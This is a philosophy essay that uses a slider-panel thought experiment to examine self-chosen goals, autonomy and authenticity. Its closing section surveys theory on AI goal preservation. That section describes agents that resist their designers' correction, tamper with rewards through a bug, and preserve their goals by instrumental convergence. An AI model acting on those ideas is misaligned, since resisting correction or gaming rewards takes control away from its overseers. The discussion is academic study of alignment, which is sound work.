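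If Tooming is right, people have something close to evaluative control over their wants. Mara could imagine the applause, her colleagues' compliments and the walk home afterwards, and her wish for admiration might weaken because it all seemed rather flat. Even if she imagined all this to weaken the wish, it would be like phoning friends in the storm. Her purpose would explain why she looked into the matter, but her desire would change because of what she found.

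This also suggests how a setting could go wrong. Suppose Mara set contemporary music to 8 but enjoyed none of the concerts. She would want it badly without having any of the reasons Tooming describes. The slider would probably start to slip, and she would have to keep pushing it back up despite her own experience.

But being satisfied by something is different from finding it worthwhile. Tooming accepts that people can have reasons of this kind for reprehensible desires, if fulfilling them would be satisfying. His account also fits Mara's wish for admiration better than her concern for her brother. She wants him to be happy even if she never hears about it, in which case his happiness couldn't satisfy her. Tooming suggests that when two people are close, one person's desires can become sensitive to what satisfies the other, though he calls this speculative. Even if he is right, Mara's reason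 for caring about her brother seems to be simply that he matters.

### When managing carries out a judgement

Often Mara will have made up her mind before she touches the panel. Gertler defends changes of this kind with the example of Diane, who finds the philosophical arguments against moral responsibility convincing. She resolves to stop condemning people, but when she sees an oil executive leave his parked SUV, she scratches it with her keys and thinks he deserves it. She takes up mindfulness meditation because she has evidence that it will weaken such feelings. In time she no longer feels inclined to blame anyone.

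Meditation isn't a way of weighing arguments, so by Moran's standard Diane has only controlled her attitude. Gertler argues that the attitude is still Diane's own and that Diane is responsible for it. Diane wanted her attitude to fit the evidence, and the evidence explains her final attitude. If she had meditated herself into agreeing with her colleagues to improve her chances of tenure, she would have had the wrong kind of reason. Gertler grants that an ideally rational person wouldn't have needed to meditate, but she thinks direct reasoning is better only because it is quicker and more reliable.

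Mara would be doing much the same if she lowered her wish for admiration to match her values. Gertler seems right that this needn't make the result any less hers. If Mara left the slider alone, she would keep acting on a goal she had already decided was too strong.

She may be sure, though, that admiration should matter less than her pupils without having a view on whether the slider should be at 2 or 3, so part of the setting will be a guess. It also matters whether she stays open to changing her mind. Gertler supposes that Diane would give up her new view if she came across a good enough argument against it. Likewise, if Mara later came to think that wanting applause made her a better performer, she should be willing to raise the slider again.

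### Which uses of the panel does the argument affect?

The argument gives Mara no reason to avoid looking at the panel, as long as she doesn't treat a reading as the answer to what she should care about. It also doesn't count against lowering a slider to match a judgement she has already made. Nor is it an objection to using the low setting to help her sit through contemporary concerts, because she would be managing herself only in order to make up her mind.

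The argument applies most clearly when Mara changes a goal for the benefits of having it, as when she sets stamps to 6 for the money. Even this can be sensible. If she were miserably in love with a man who didn't love her, she might turn the feeling down so she could sleep. That seems no worse than taking a painkiller, but it wouldn't mean she had decided he wasn't worth loving.

Merely owning a panel doesn't reduce Mara's authorship of her goals, since she can still make up her mind in all the ways she could before. But changing a hundred settings doesn't show that she has made up her mind a hundred times. The danger is that managing herself will become a habit because it is so much quicker. She might need a whole winter to work out whether the cello still deserves its place in her life, but she can move the slider in a second. If she did this whenever a goal became inconvenient, she might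 seldom ask whether the goal was worth keeping. An augmented reasoner that changed its goals only after settling what they should be would avoid this problem, however often it changed them.

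## When is a goal that one gave oneself one's own?

Suppose Mara avoids this danger. She spends a month thinking about her pupils, concludes that they deserve more from her, and moves their slider from 4 to 8. A year later she gives them most of her evenings and would defend doing so to anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether we can tell that the goal is hers from how she is now, or also need to know about that month.

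In structural theories, only an agent's present psychology matters. Frankfurt's is the best known, and he openly accepted that it makes the agent's history irrelevant. If someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, he wrote, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele, *Moral Responsibility*, 2025). Frankfurt was writing about moral responsibility, as many people in this debate do, but there is the same disagreement about whether history matters to autonomy and authorship.

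Historical theories hold that the origin of a goal matters too. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an early version by John Christman, on which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. A man who notices himself growing fond of gardening and doesn't mind would meet these conditions, unless he accepted the fondness only because a cult had trained him never to question his feelings.

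### Ann and Beth

Historical theorists rely heavily on stories about manipulation. In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr retells one of Mele's. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over many years. She thinks long days in the office would ruin her life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists, who find that Ann's productivity comes from how she ranks her values. He then has brainwashers give Beth the same ranking and erase every value that competes with it. Suppose they do this in one night, and Beth then stays at the office into the evening to review a journal manuscript, which she would never have done before.

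Beth likes her new life, approves of it and can explain why philosophy is worth the time. She now matches Ann in every respect relevant to any structural theory. Such theories therefore imply that if Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own, Beth's is too, which many people find hard to believe.

Some structural theorists look for a hidden difference. David Shoemaker, for example, suggests that victims of mind control can't critically examine their implanted values. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, answers that the brainwashers could leave Beth able to reflect but make the new values so central that she used them to judge everything else about herself and seldom thought to judge the values themselves.

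According to Mele's own theory, what is wrong with Beth's new values is that the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and that she is now practically unable to get rid of the values they gave her. In *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, Michael McKenna defends Frankfurt's side and argues that historical theorists still haven't discredited their rivals.

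Cyr takes a middle position. He thinks that Beth's present psychology is enough to make her responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but that she is less responsible than Ann would be because she had no control over acquiring the values she acts on. He compares her to a young child, who also starts with a character she didn't choose and needs time to reflect on it and reshape it. Authorship seems similar. On her first evening in the office, Beth is hardly the author of her devotion to philosophy. If she were still there ten years later, having had doubts and worked through them, it would be strange to say that her devotion was still entirely the dean's doing.

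### When Beth hires the brainwashers

Now suppose there is no dean. Beth has envied Ann for years, thinks the matter over, and hires the same team to do the same thing to her. She wakes up with exactly the values she had in the first story.

On a structural theory, the verdict is the same in both stories, because Beth's psychology the next morning is the same. On a historical theory, the verdicts differ. As Weimer notes, Mele doesn't count bypassing against a goal if the agent arranged it herself. The condition Mele now defends covers only manipulation that the agent didn't consent to and isn't responsible for. Beth also passes Christman's early test, provided that she wasn't deceiving herself when she made the appointment. Mara would pass both tests too. A historical theory can therefore count the dean's intervention against a goal without counting the panel against it.

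Mele's exemption looks too broad if Beth books the team on a drunken evening after a journal rejects her paper. She arranged the change herself, but she was in no state to judge it. Christman's conditions deal with this case better, because drunkenness inhibits self-reflection.

Developing a desire autonomously isn't enough to make it one's own either. Weimer discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful reflection, makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later judges the experiment too dangerous but can't get rid of the desire, so she no longer possesses it autonomously. Mara could never get stuck like this, because she can lower any slider.

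But Weimer adds another experimenter, who has the willpower and the treatment programmes she would need to quit, though her addiction keeps her from ever thinking rationally about whether she should. He concludes that a goal remains a person's own only if she can both recognise new information that calls for reviewing it and act on the result of the review. The panel guarantees that Mara can act on a review, but she may still not see the need for one.

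Cyr discusses Marcela Herdova's more general doubt about choosing one's own values. Herdova draws on L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which people can't properly imagine beforehand and which change what they care about. She argues that any major change in someone's values is such an experience, so nobody can rationally choose it for the reasons that might justify it. Beth, for example, can't know beforehand what it is like to love working as many hours as Ann does. If Herdova is right, hiring the brainwashers differs less from being their victim than it seemed to.

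The doubt applies to some uses of the panel more than others. When Mara raises her concern for her pupils from 4 to 8, she already knows what it is like to care about them, and she could try 6 for a while first. If she added a passion for stamps, she would know much less about what she was getting.

### Sour grapes

People also change their own goals without noticing. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what a person can get without her intending it. He contrasts it with character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her wants to suit options she knows are limited.

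Suppose Mara has auditioned for a national orchestra five times and failed. In one version, she comes to think she never much wanted to play in an orchestra anyway, and the slider for that desire slips from 7 to 2 without her noticing. In another, she still wants it badly, decides that the wish is making her miserable for nothing, and moves the slider from 7 to 2 herself. Both changes happen because she can't get in and leave her wanting the same things, but Elster thinks that only the unnoticed change threatens her autonomy.

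Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees but finds that Elster draws the line in several incompatible ways. Elster calls adaptation "purely causal", though character planning presumably has causes too. He says adaptation happens without the agent's awareness, but so does the formation of most preferences, including ordinary wishes for food and sleep. He also says drives shape adaptive preferences, while preferences about preferences guide character planning. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to want only obedient desires, and who therefore unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Here a higher-order preference shapes her desires, and it may itself have adapted to the few choices open to her.

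Colburn himself starts from the idea that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person's decision isn't really hers if it is due to what he calls covert influence. An influence is covert if it would stop explaining her preference once she knew that it did. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. They may say that ice cream is delicious, but they can't sincerely think that the hidden frames are their reason for wanting it. If they found out, they would have to find another reason or disown the desire. The fox is in the same position, because he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

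This explains why the two versions of Mara's story differ. When she moves the slider herself, she knows why she wants orchestral life less. Colburn allows that she could even use covert means, such as asking an expert in hidden persuasion to influence her, because her decision to do so would not be hidden from her.

His definition may be too narrow. Mara could learn from the panel that her wish had faded because she kept failing, and find that the wish didn't come back. She might be relieved and leave the slider at 2. Colburn would say that the explanation of her preference has changed, since she now keeps it for the sake of peace. He would be right about why she keeps it, but her failures would still explain how she came to have it. It seems better to say that the preference wasn't her own while its explanation was hidden, and became more her own when she learned the explanation and decided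 to keep the preference.

Character planning can also go wrong. Suppose a woman whose husband forbids her to work, travel or see her friends owns a panel and deliberately lowers her wishes for all of these. The change isn't covert. Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's worry that Elster can't distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone tries to eliminate desires because her options have become so few. The woman's lowered goals may well be her own, in the sense that she chose them knowingly. It is still terrible that she had to, and we shouldn't take her contentment as evidence that her husband treats her well.

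### Mark's sliders

Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful" (1997) describes a man who has to choose nearly all his preferences. At twelve, Mark has a brain tumour that floods him with a natural opiate and makes him almost completely happy. Doctors remove the tumour, but the damage leaves him able to feel only dread and sadness for nearly two decades. Then Dr Durrani fits him with a prosthesis, a network she based on the brains of four thousand dead men. She expects Mark to pare it down to a version of his own.

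Mark wakes up liking everything. He rates every piece of music at least 18 out of 20 and finds everyone around him beautiful. Durrani gives him software with an imaginary slider for setting how much pleasure each thing gives him, and he makes himself crave fruit instead of junk food. He gets a job in a bookshop and hopes to fall in love, but the four thousand men loved such different people that nothing in him favours anybody. So he turns off his interest in everyone for a week, then turns it back on when a woman called Julia walks in. It works, and they start seeing each other. When he finally tells her how it happened, she at first replies that they chose each other. The next day she leaves him, because she doesn't want a relationship with four thousand dead men. He could switch off his grief, but he doesn't.

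Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, uses the story to defend Frankfurt's theory of free will against the manipulation cases. At the end of the story, Mark thinks that his parents and millions of ancestors were already in his head, so four thousand more men make little difference. Cyr builds on this thought. He argues that if people ever act freely, there must be a first time, and they can't have had any control over the character they act from then, because that would have required acting freely earlier. So it must be possible to act freely from a character one didn't shape at all. If that is possible for a child, he concludes, it is possible for Mark, and for victims of manipulation too, though they may be less free than other adults.

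Cyr considers the objection that Mark at least knows where his likings came from, whereas a victim of secret manipulation doesn't. He replies that ordinary people don't know exactly where theirs came from either. He also responds to sceptics who argue as Strawson does, saying that they demand an impossible amount of control.

Cyr seems right about Mark. Mark's choice of Julia is odd, but it drew on a wish to love one person above all others, which most of the dead men had shared. Beth's case is harder because the dean's brainwashers destroyed values she had worked out over many years, whereas a child has no earlier values of her own and Mark had spent most of his life unable to enjoy anything. Mele's present condition applies only to people like Beth, whose old values ruled out the new behaviour and who were responsible for having those values. A historical theorist can therefore agree with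 Cyr about children and Mark and still think that the dean took something from Beth.

Mara has more to lose than Mark did. He had almost no settled preferences when he started using the software, so he had little to overwrite. Mara has a brother, a profession, and opinions about both that she has formed over thirty years.

### An edit that approves of itself

Suppose a booking agent rings Mara late one evening and offers her a long solo tour. She would have to neglect her pupils, so she lowers her concern for them from 8 to 2. She knows she would be ashamed of neglecting them, because being dependable is also one of her final goals, so she lowers that goal to 1 and raises worldly success to 9. A year later she has cancelled thirty lessons. She thinks carefully about what she did that evening and concludes that it was the best decision of her life.

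Her approval proves little, because she has changed the standard she would have used to condemn the change. If she had set dependability to 10 and success to 0 that evening, she would be just as pleased with the opposite result. On Weimer's description, Beth is in the same condition after the brainwashing, except that Mara brought hers about herself.

Suppose Mara initially thinks a change is as likely to be good as to be a mistake. If she leaves her standards alone, she might approve of 90 per cent of her good changes and 30 per cent of her mistakes. Finding that she approves should then raise her confidence that the change was good from 50 to 75 per cent. But if she has altered her standards so that she will approve of 99 per cent of both good changes and mistakes, finding that she approves should leave her confidence at 50 per cent.

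A structural theorist could accept all this, because on Frankfurt's theory Mara's approval helps make the goal her own and needn't also be evidence that she chose well. But the panel makes approval easy to produce. Indoctrination does too, which is why Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, denies that higher-order desires can guarantee autonomy.

Philosophy Talk's *Why Not Change Your Core Self?* (2019) tests the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose you could change all your tastes overnight by snapping your fingers. Your friends' tastes would change to match, you would know all about your new favourite things, and you would be glad to have your new preferences. The essay predicts that you would still refuse, and infers that liking a preference isn't what makes it yours. That inference is shaky. You might refuse because your present tastes give you no reason to want the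 new ones, but the new ones could still be yours once you had them. The essay ends by raising the possibility that the reluctance is only a bias.

Mara needs a test whose result the edit can't influence. Before the edit, she could ask whether she approves, on reflection, of the whole change and of the standards she would have afterwards. This would probably have stopped her on the night of the phone call. But it gives her present standards complete authority, however she got them. Friedman's obedient wife would approve in advance of deleting her last disobedient wish. Someone trying to grow into a value she only half understands, like Callard's music student, would also struggle to pass the test, since she can't yet say what she would be approving of.

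Mara could also judge the change by the goals she left alone. If she hadn't changed her goal of being dependable, she would have gone on objecting to every cancelled lesson. This check works well for small changes, and better when she edits a minor goal and judges the edit by central goals she has kept. It is much weaker when she has changed the central goals. The tour hasn't changed her love of the cello, but that love gives her no reason to object to cancelled lessons.

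Being able to reverse a change in one's values is a weaker safeguard than it may sound. Mele imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of values and can shed any of them. He thinks that if such a being is possible, and can shed her values instantly, she may possess them autonomously from the start. Mara, like Athena, can shed her values, but after the tour she has no wish to move the sliders back, so this ability makes no practical difference. She would do better with sliders that returned to their old positions after a month unless she had asked in advance for longer. She could then judge the month by her old standards while still remembering it.

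Finally, she could ask whether she understands what she changed. In later work that Weimer describes, Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from a goal after sustained reflection on how she came to have it. This test would help if Mara had forgotten that evening and read about it in the panel's log. But Weimer points out that the person's answer depends on her present psychology, so a thorough enough edit would pass. If Mara read the log and felt no discomfort, she should at least notice that she had lowered the goal that would have made her uncomfortable. Understanding this would give her a reason to distrust her approval of the edit, though it wouldn't settle whether the edit was a mistake.

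None of these tests is enough alone. Approval beforehand seems the most important, because it is the only one that uses standards the edit can't have touched. But Mara might learn something afterwards that she couldn't have known when she approved the edit. Richard Arneson, whom Weimer also discusses, thinks that an autonomous person decides how much contrary evidence would make her reconsider her plans, and stays willing to revise that threshold if something surprising gives her reason to doubt it. Mara could use this idea to guard against that weakness. Before the tour, she could tell her brother to make her go through the log and her old settings if three pupils gave up the cello. She might no longer care about the pupils by then, but she would at least have to hear the case she would once have made.

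### Making oneself and finding oneself

Some philosophers think all such tests leave out whether the new goal is true to the person who has it. Erler (2013) remarks in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change* that people praise actresses for staying true to themselves when they refuse cosmetic surgery, and call rock bands sellouts if they soften their music for a record company. Erler distinguishes accounts of authenticity that emphasise self-creation from those that emphasise discovering a true self.

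David DeGrazia defends the self-creation view in "Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation" (2000). He imagines a woman, Marina, who isn't ill but wants to take Prozac to become more confident and outgoing. DeGrazia argues that the result can be authentic even though a drug helped produce it, because becoming that sort of person is her own project. On this view, a person may change as much as she likes if she does so autonomously and honestly, which means that she makes the decision herself, doesn't deceive herself about what she is doing, and doesn't pretend to others that she was always like this.

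On a true-self view, a person can betray herself even through a change she freely chooses. Carl Elliott worries that giving someone a different personality alters "the very core of what the person is". If being a show-off is part of Mara's core, then on a view like this she shouldn't lower her wish for admiration to 2, even though she thinks the wish is childish. She could still use the panel to remove a fear of criticism if it keeps her from playing as she really wants to, because removing it would let her true self show.

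The two views differ most clearly when someone is paid to adopt a goal. Suppose a record company pays Mara to love light music, and she thinks it over, adds the goal and tells everyone why. DeGrazia's conditions seem to allow this, while a true-self theorist would call it selling out. That complaint has some force, but one can make it without believing in a true self, because the payment is the wrong kind of reason to love light music, like the million dollars for caring about stamps.

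True-self theorists also have to say which of Mara's traits belong to the core. She might count the ones she likes, and experiments suggest that people often do something similar when they judge others. Erler argues that existing self-creation and true-self accounts are both unsatisfactory. He proposes an account of the true self that draws on a person's life story, and he rejects the belief that a true self never changes. He concludes that someone could in principle use technology to change her mood or personality in a fully authentic way, though some changes would be inauthentic.

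The self-creation view fits Mark better, since he had hardly any self to discover after his operation. It helps Mara less after the tour, when she admires the change with the same altered taste she had when she made it. A true self would help her then, because it could show that she had gone wrong even though she was satisfied. But if the panel can change her deepest goals, the edit may have changed her true self too, so she would have to consult it before moving the sliders.

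## Would a rational agent use the power to change its final goals?

If Mara consults her present goals before she moves a slider, they will usually count against moving it. She wants her brother to be happy next year as well as today, and she is more likely to help him next year if she still cares about him. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued more generally that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it will achieve more of what it wants now if its future self wants the same things. If he is right, an augmented reasoner with complete control over its final goals might hardly ever use it.

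Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some means are useful for almost any end, so intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably pursue them. These include preserving one's goals, survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to pursue all of these, including keeping that goal. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving goals is in a sense more basic than surviving. A program that can copy itself to a new machine has little reason to protect the old one, but a strong reason to ensure that the copy has the same goal.

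The argument concerns instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends, and it doesn't assume that the ends are sensible. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man might still be excellent at finding means to his ends. If he had a panel, he would leave his indifference as it was, because without it he would later accept aches on Wednesdays to avoid agony on Tuesdays, which is worse by his present standards.

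### Reasons to change a goal

Bostrom accepts that an agent may sometimes have reason to change a final goal. A complicated goal may not be worth the storage it takes up if the complicated part will almost never affect what the agent does. Other agents may also be able to read the agent's goals and respond to them, so a trader that could prove it valued honesty for its own sake might get better deals.

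James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that an artificial general intelligence might rewrite its utility function to bargain, cooperate or resist blackmail more effectively. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If bargaining pushed the most intelligent agents towards similar goals, intelligence and goals would not be independent.

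Häggström gives a starker example in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). A more powerful AI kidnaps a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips, reads its source code and orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. The machine can't pretend to obey, because its captor can see its real goal. If obeying would lead to more paperclips in the world, the machine has a reason to obey, but only for the sake of paperclips. Like Mara when she set stamps to 6 for the money, it would acquire a new goal without having concluded that the goal was worth pursuing.

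An agent may also have goals about its own goals. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child and expect to love it for its own sake, although they don't much like children now. They may want to become people who care about someone else in that way, or they may want the experience of being parents, which involves coming to love the child.

Mara's wish to care less about admiration is also a goal about a goal. Suppose lowering the slider would mean less applause for her, a loss of 3 by her present goals. If being less vain is worth 5 to her for its own sake, lowering it is a net gain of 2 by those same goals. So an agent that judges every change by its present goals won't necessarily keep all of them.

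Philosophers disagree about how far the case for goal preservation extends. Gallow uses decision theory to ask what instrumental rationality would favour if an agent's basic desires were random, and finds that it would still favour keeping them to some extent. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. An action might promote a goal by making success more likely, or it might have to fit the goal in some other way. Sharadin argues that both accounts undermine the support for Bostrom's conclusions.

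### Three ways to value a change

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. At each time step in their model, the agent acts in the world and selects the utility function it will use at the next step, which can be the one it already has. It then receives an observation. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does after any history of actions and observations.

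The agent picks the action with the highest value, Q. The three kinds of agent calculate Q differently:

Hedonistic: Qʰ = Eᵢ( Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(hₖ) )

Ignorant: Qⁱ = Eᵢ( Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ) )

Realistic: Qʳ = Eᵣ( Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ) )

Here t is the present step, and k is each step from t onwards. The history up to and including step k is hₖ, which leaves out any changes the agent has made to itself. A utility function u gives that history a score between 0 and 1. The present utility function is uₜ, and uₖ₊₁ is the one the agent will have selected at step k. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and multiplying by γᵏ⁻ᵗ makes later scores count for less. If γ is 0.9, a score two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full value. Σ adds up the discounted scores for all the steps.

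E is the average of this total over all possible futures, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is given the action it is considering. The two versions of E differ in which policy is used to predict the agent's later actions. Eᵢ uses the policy the agent is now considering, whatever changes it makes to itself, while Eᵣ uses the policy the agent will have after those changes.

For example, take an agent that wants to prove theorems and expects to prove 6. It could switch to wanting to count to ten, and it would then do that 10 times and prove no theorems. For simplicity, we can score each theorem or completed count as 1 and ignore discounting.

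| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent gives switching a value of 10 because it will want to count after the switch. The realistic agent judges by its present goal, which gives counting no value, and it sees that it would prove no theorems after switching. The ignorant agent also judges by its present goal, but it expects to keep proving theorems even after it stops wanting to.

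The hedonistic agent's comparison of 10 with 6 also assumes that a count is worth as much as a theorem. Neither goal supports this assumption, since counting has no value under the present goal and theorems have none under the later one. The realistic agent doesn't need to compare the goals this way.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result about each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to select a utility function that scores everything as 1. That gives it the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), whatever it does in the world. An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent, so it might damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting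 its code to run faster. The guarantee of equally good actions covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a later policy might handle other situations badly.

A realistic agent would probably not reset its wish for admiration after every compliment or snub, as the erratic Mara did. Greater power to change one's goals therefore needn't lead to more changes, or to goals that follow one's moods.

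### The desire machine

In an example from the same paper, an agent is rewarded for winning at chess. It discovers a bug in the text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, and might then care only about making sure that nobody changed it back. A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because it would see that its future self would have no reason to play well. But the theorem doesn't rule out a realistic agent tampering with the chess program to get rewards for games it hasn't won, because this would change its observations rather than its utility function.

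A hedonistic agent with full control over its goals has what we could call a desire machine. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would make people feel as though they had everything they wanted. A desire machine would instead leave their beliefs accurate and change their desires to fit the world. It could make Mara, a cello teacher who has failed five auditions for a national orchestra, want to be a cello teacher who has failed five auditions. All her desires would then be satisfied without her being deceived.

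Most of her present goals give her no reason to use this machine. She wants to play in an orchestra, and she won't be any closer to that if she stops wanting it. If she also wants peace of mind, she has some reason to lower the slider, but she has to weigh that reason against her other present goals. A hedonistic agent would count the satisfaction of desires it doesn't yet have as a reason to use the machine. Mara made a similar mistake after her year on tour, when she judged the edit by the standards it had given her.

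### What the theorem leaves out

Everitt and colleagues' result about realistic agents depends on two assumptions that exclude most of Bostrom's exceptions. The agent's utility function can't reward or penalise changes the agent makes to itself, so the agent can't want to be less vain for its own sake. Such changes also can't affect what the agent observes, so nobody can read its goals and treat it differently because of them. The theorem doesn't apply to Mara because she has second-order desires, though her present goals would still give her reason to reject most changes.

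Everitt and colleagues also discuss problems with realistic agents. An agent given the wrong utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers intended its utility function to change as it learned, the agent would want to turn itself into one that no longer learned. Similarly, if Mara tried to preserve her present tastes, she might stop going to contemporary concerts as soon as she suspected that they could change what she cared about. Callard's music student avoids this problem because she already wants her taste to improve.

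The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent is only nearly perfect. Suppose its first choice falls short of the best possible one by at most a small amount, ε, in discounted value. Because a loss at step t is discounted by a factor of γᵗ⁻¹ at the start, the agent can turn itself into one that loses as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ from step t onwards. This possible loss grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could have gained.

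With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the most an agent can gain from any step onwards is 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.8 at the twenty-first and about 6.8 at the forty-first, and it reaches 10 by the forty-fifth. Discounted back to the first step, none of these losses is worth more than 0.1. They matter to anyone who cares more about later steps than the discount factor allows for, as designers might if they had added discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

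Tětek and colleagues find that mistaken knowledge is less dangerous. They consider agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too low a discount factor. With γ still at 0.9, a utility function that is wrong by at most 0.1 at each step can reduce the agent's discounted utility by at most 2, however long it runs. The original error remains but doesn't grow, because the agent would reject any change that looked worse according to its nearly correct knowledge.

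These are worst cases, in which the agent can change itself completely at any time and nobody corrects it. Mara's situation is less extreme, but she also makes mistakes and probably cares less about the distant future than about this month. She might make a change tonight with little concern for its worst effects, which would come twenty years later. By then she might have lost the goals that would have led her to undo it, though her brother could still tell her that something had gone wrong.

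### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Everitt and colleagues show what an agent will do if it judges the future by its present goals, but they don't show that dropping a goal would be irrational. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality never forbids an agent from dropping a goal.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will no longer want to paint the wall on the second. She paints all day without pressing the button, and the next day she leaves the wall half finished. She worked towards her goal while she had it and stopped only when she no longer had it, so there seems to be no time at which she had a goal and failed to take the means to it.

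Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Marian may have had no good reason to give up on the wall, and she may be less happy without it, but neither would make her irrational about means. Bostrom and Omohundro can't appeal to ends-rationality, because they want their conclusion to hold for agents with almost any goals, however pointless. Southan, Ward and Semler agree that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals. They claim only that an agent that dropped its goal wouldn't be making an instrumental mistake. Marian also isn't a hedonistic agent, since she doesn't give up the goal to be better satisfied.

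If Mara wants to run a marathon and learns that she would have to train at five every morning, she can give up the marathon without being irrational. She would be irrational if she still intended to run it but refused to train. Many philosophers therefore think that instrumental rationality requires people either to take the necessary means to an end or to give up the end.

Critics reply that Marian makes her mistake on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore as necessary as buying enough paint. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this objection. They agree that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of the means it will later need to achieve its end. If Marian threw away her brushes on the first evening, she would have a goal the next day that she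 couldn't achieve, but if she gives up the goal itself, she never has a goal that she has failed to achieve. The critics answer that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its end, and that this is already true of Marian on the first day, before she has failed to achieve anything.

Who is right seems to depend on the sort of goal. If Mara wants an ice cream but stops wanting it on the way to the shop, nothing has gone wrong, because she wanted it only on the condition that she would still feel like it. But she wants her brother to be well in ten years whether or not she still cares about him then. If she set his slider to 0 for no particular reason, she would be letting him down by a standard she still held as she moved it. The timing argument therefore seems right about desires like the one for ice cream, but wrong about concerns like the one for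 her brother.

Mara's desire for ice cream is a counterexample to some critics' stronger claim that an agent that doesn't mind losing a goal never really had it. Southan, Ward and Semler could add that a superintelligence might pursue goals for their own sake without caring about them as people care about their families. Bostrom's thesis requires that goal preservation follow from instrumental rationality alone, and it may not. An agent would still be likely to preserve its goals if they were about the future in the way that Mara's concern for her brother is, and designers who want an agent to carry out long projects have a reason to build one like that.

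### Does autonomy require a changeable goal?

Totschnig says that an agent with a predetermined and unchangeable goal lacks autonomy in the philosophical sense, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. He says the prevailing view that an AI can't rationally change its final goal relies on questionable assumptions about goals and values. He argues that an AI that developed a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its final goal.

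In her published reply, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) explains that for Totschnig, goals get their force from an agent's values, which the agent could also use to interpret or replace a goal. Totschnig follows Steve Petersen, who finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that could never rethink what a paperclip is, for example by considering what paperclips are for. Dennis agrees that this is hard to imagine, but she isn't convinced that such a machine is therefore impossible.

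Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a related objection to arguments that AI threatens humanity. They say these arguments first assume that a superintelligence has general intelligence, which should include the ability to reflect on its goals, but then assume that it has only instrumental intelligence and so never questions them. Häggström replies that the paperclip machine can consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, which would usually favour the goal it has. This seems right about a machine with only one final goal, since it could understand every argument for preserving ecosystems and still have no reason of its own to adopt that goal.

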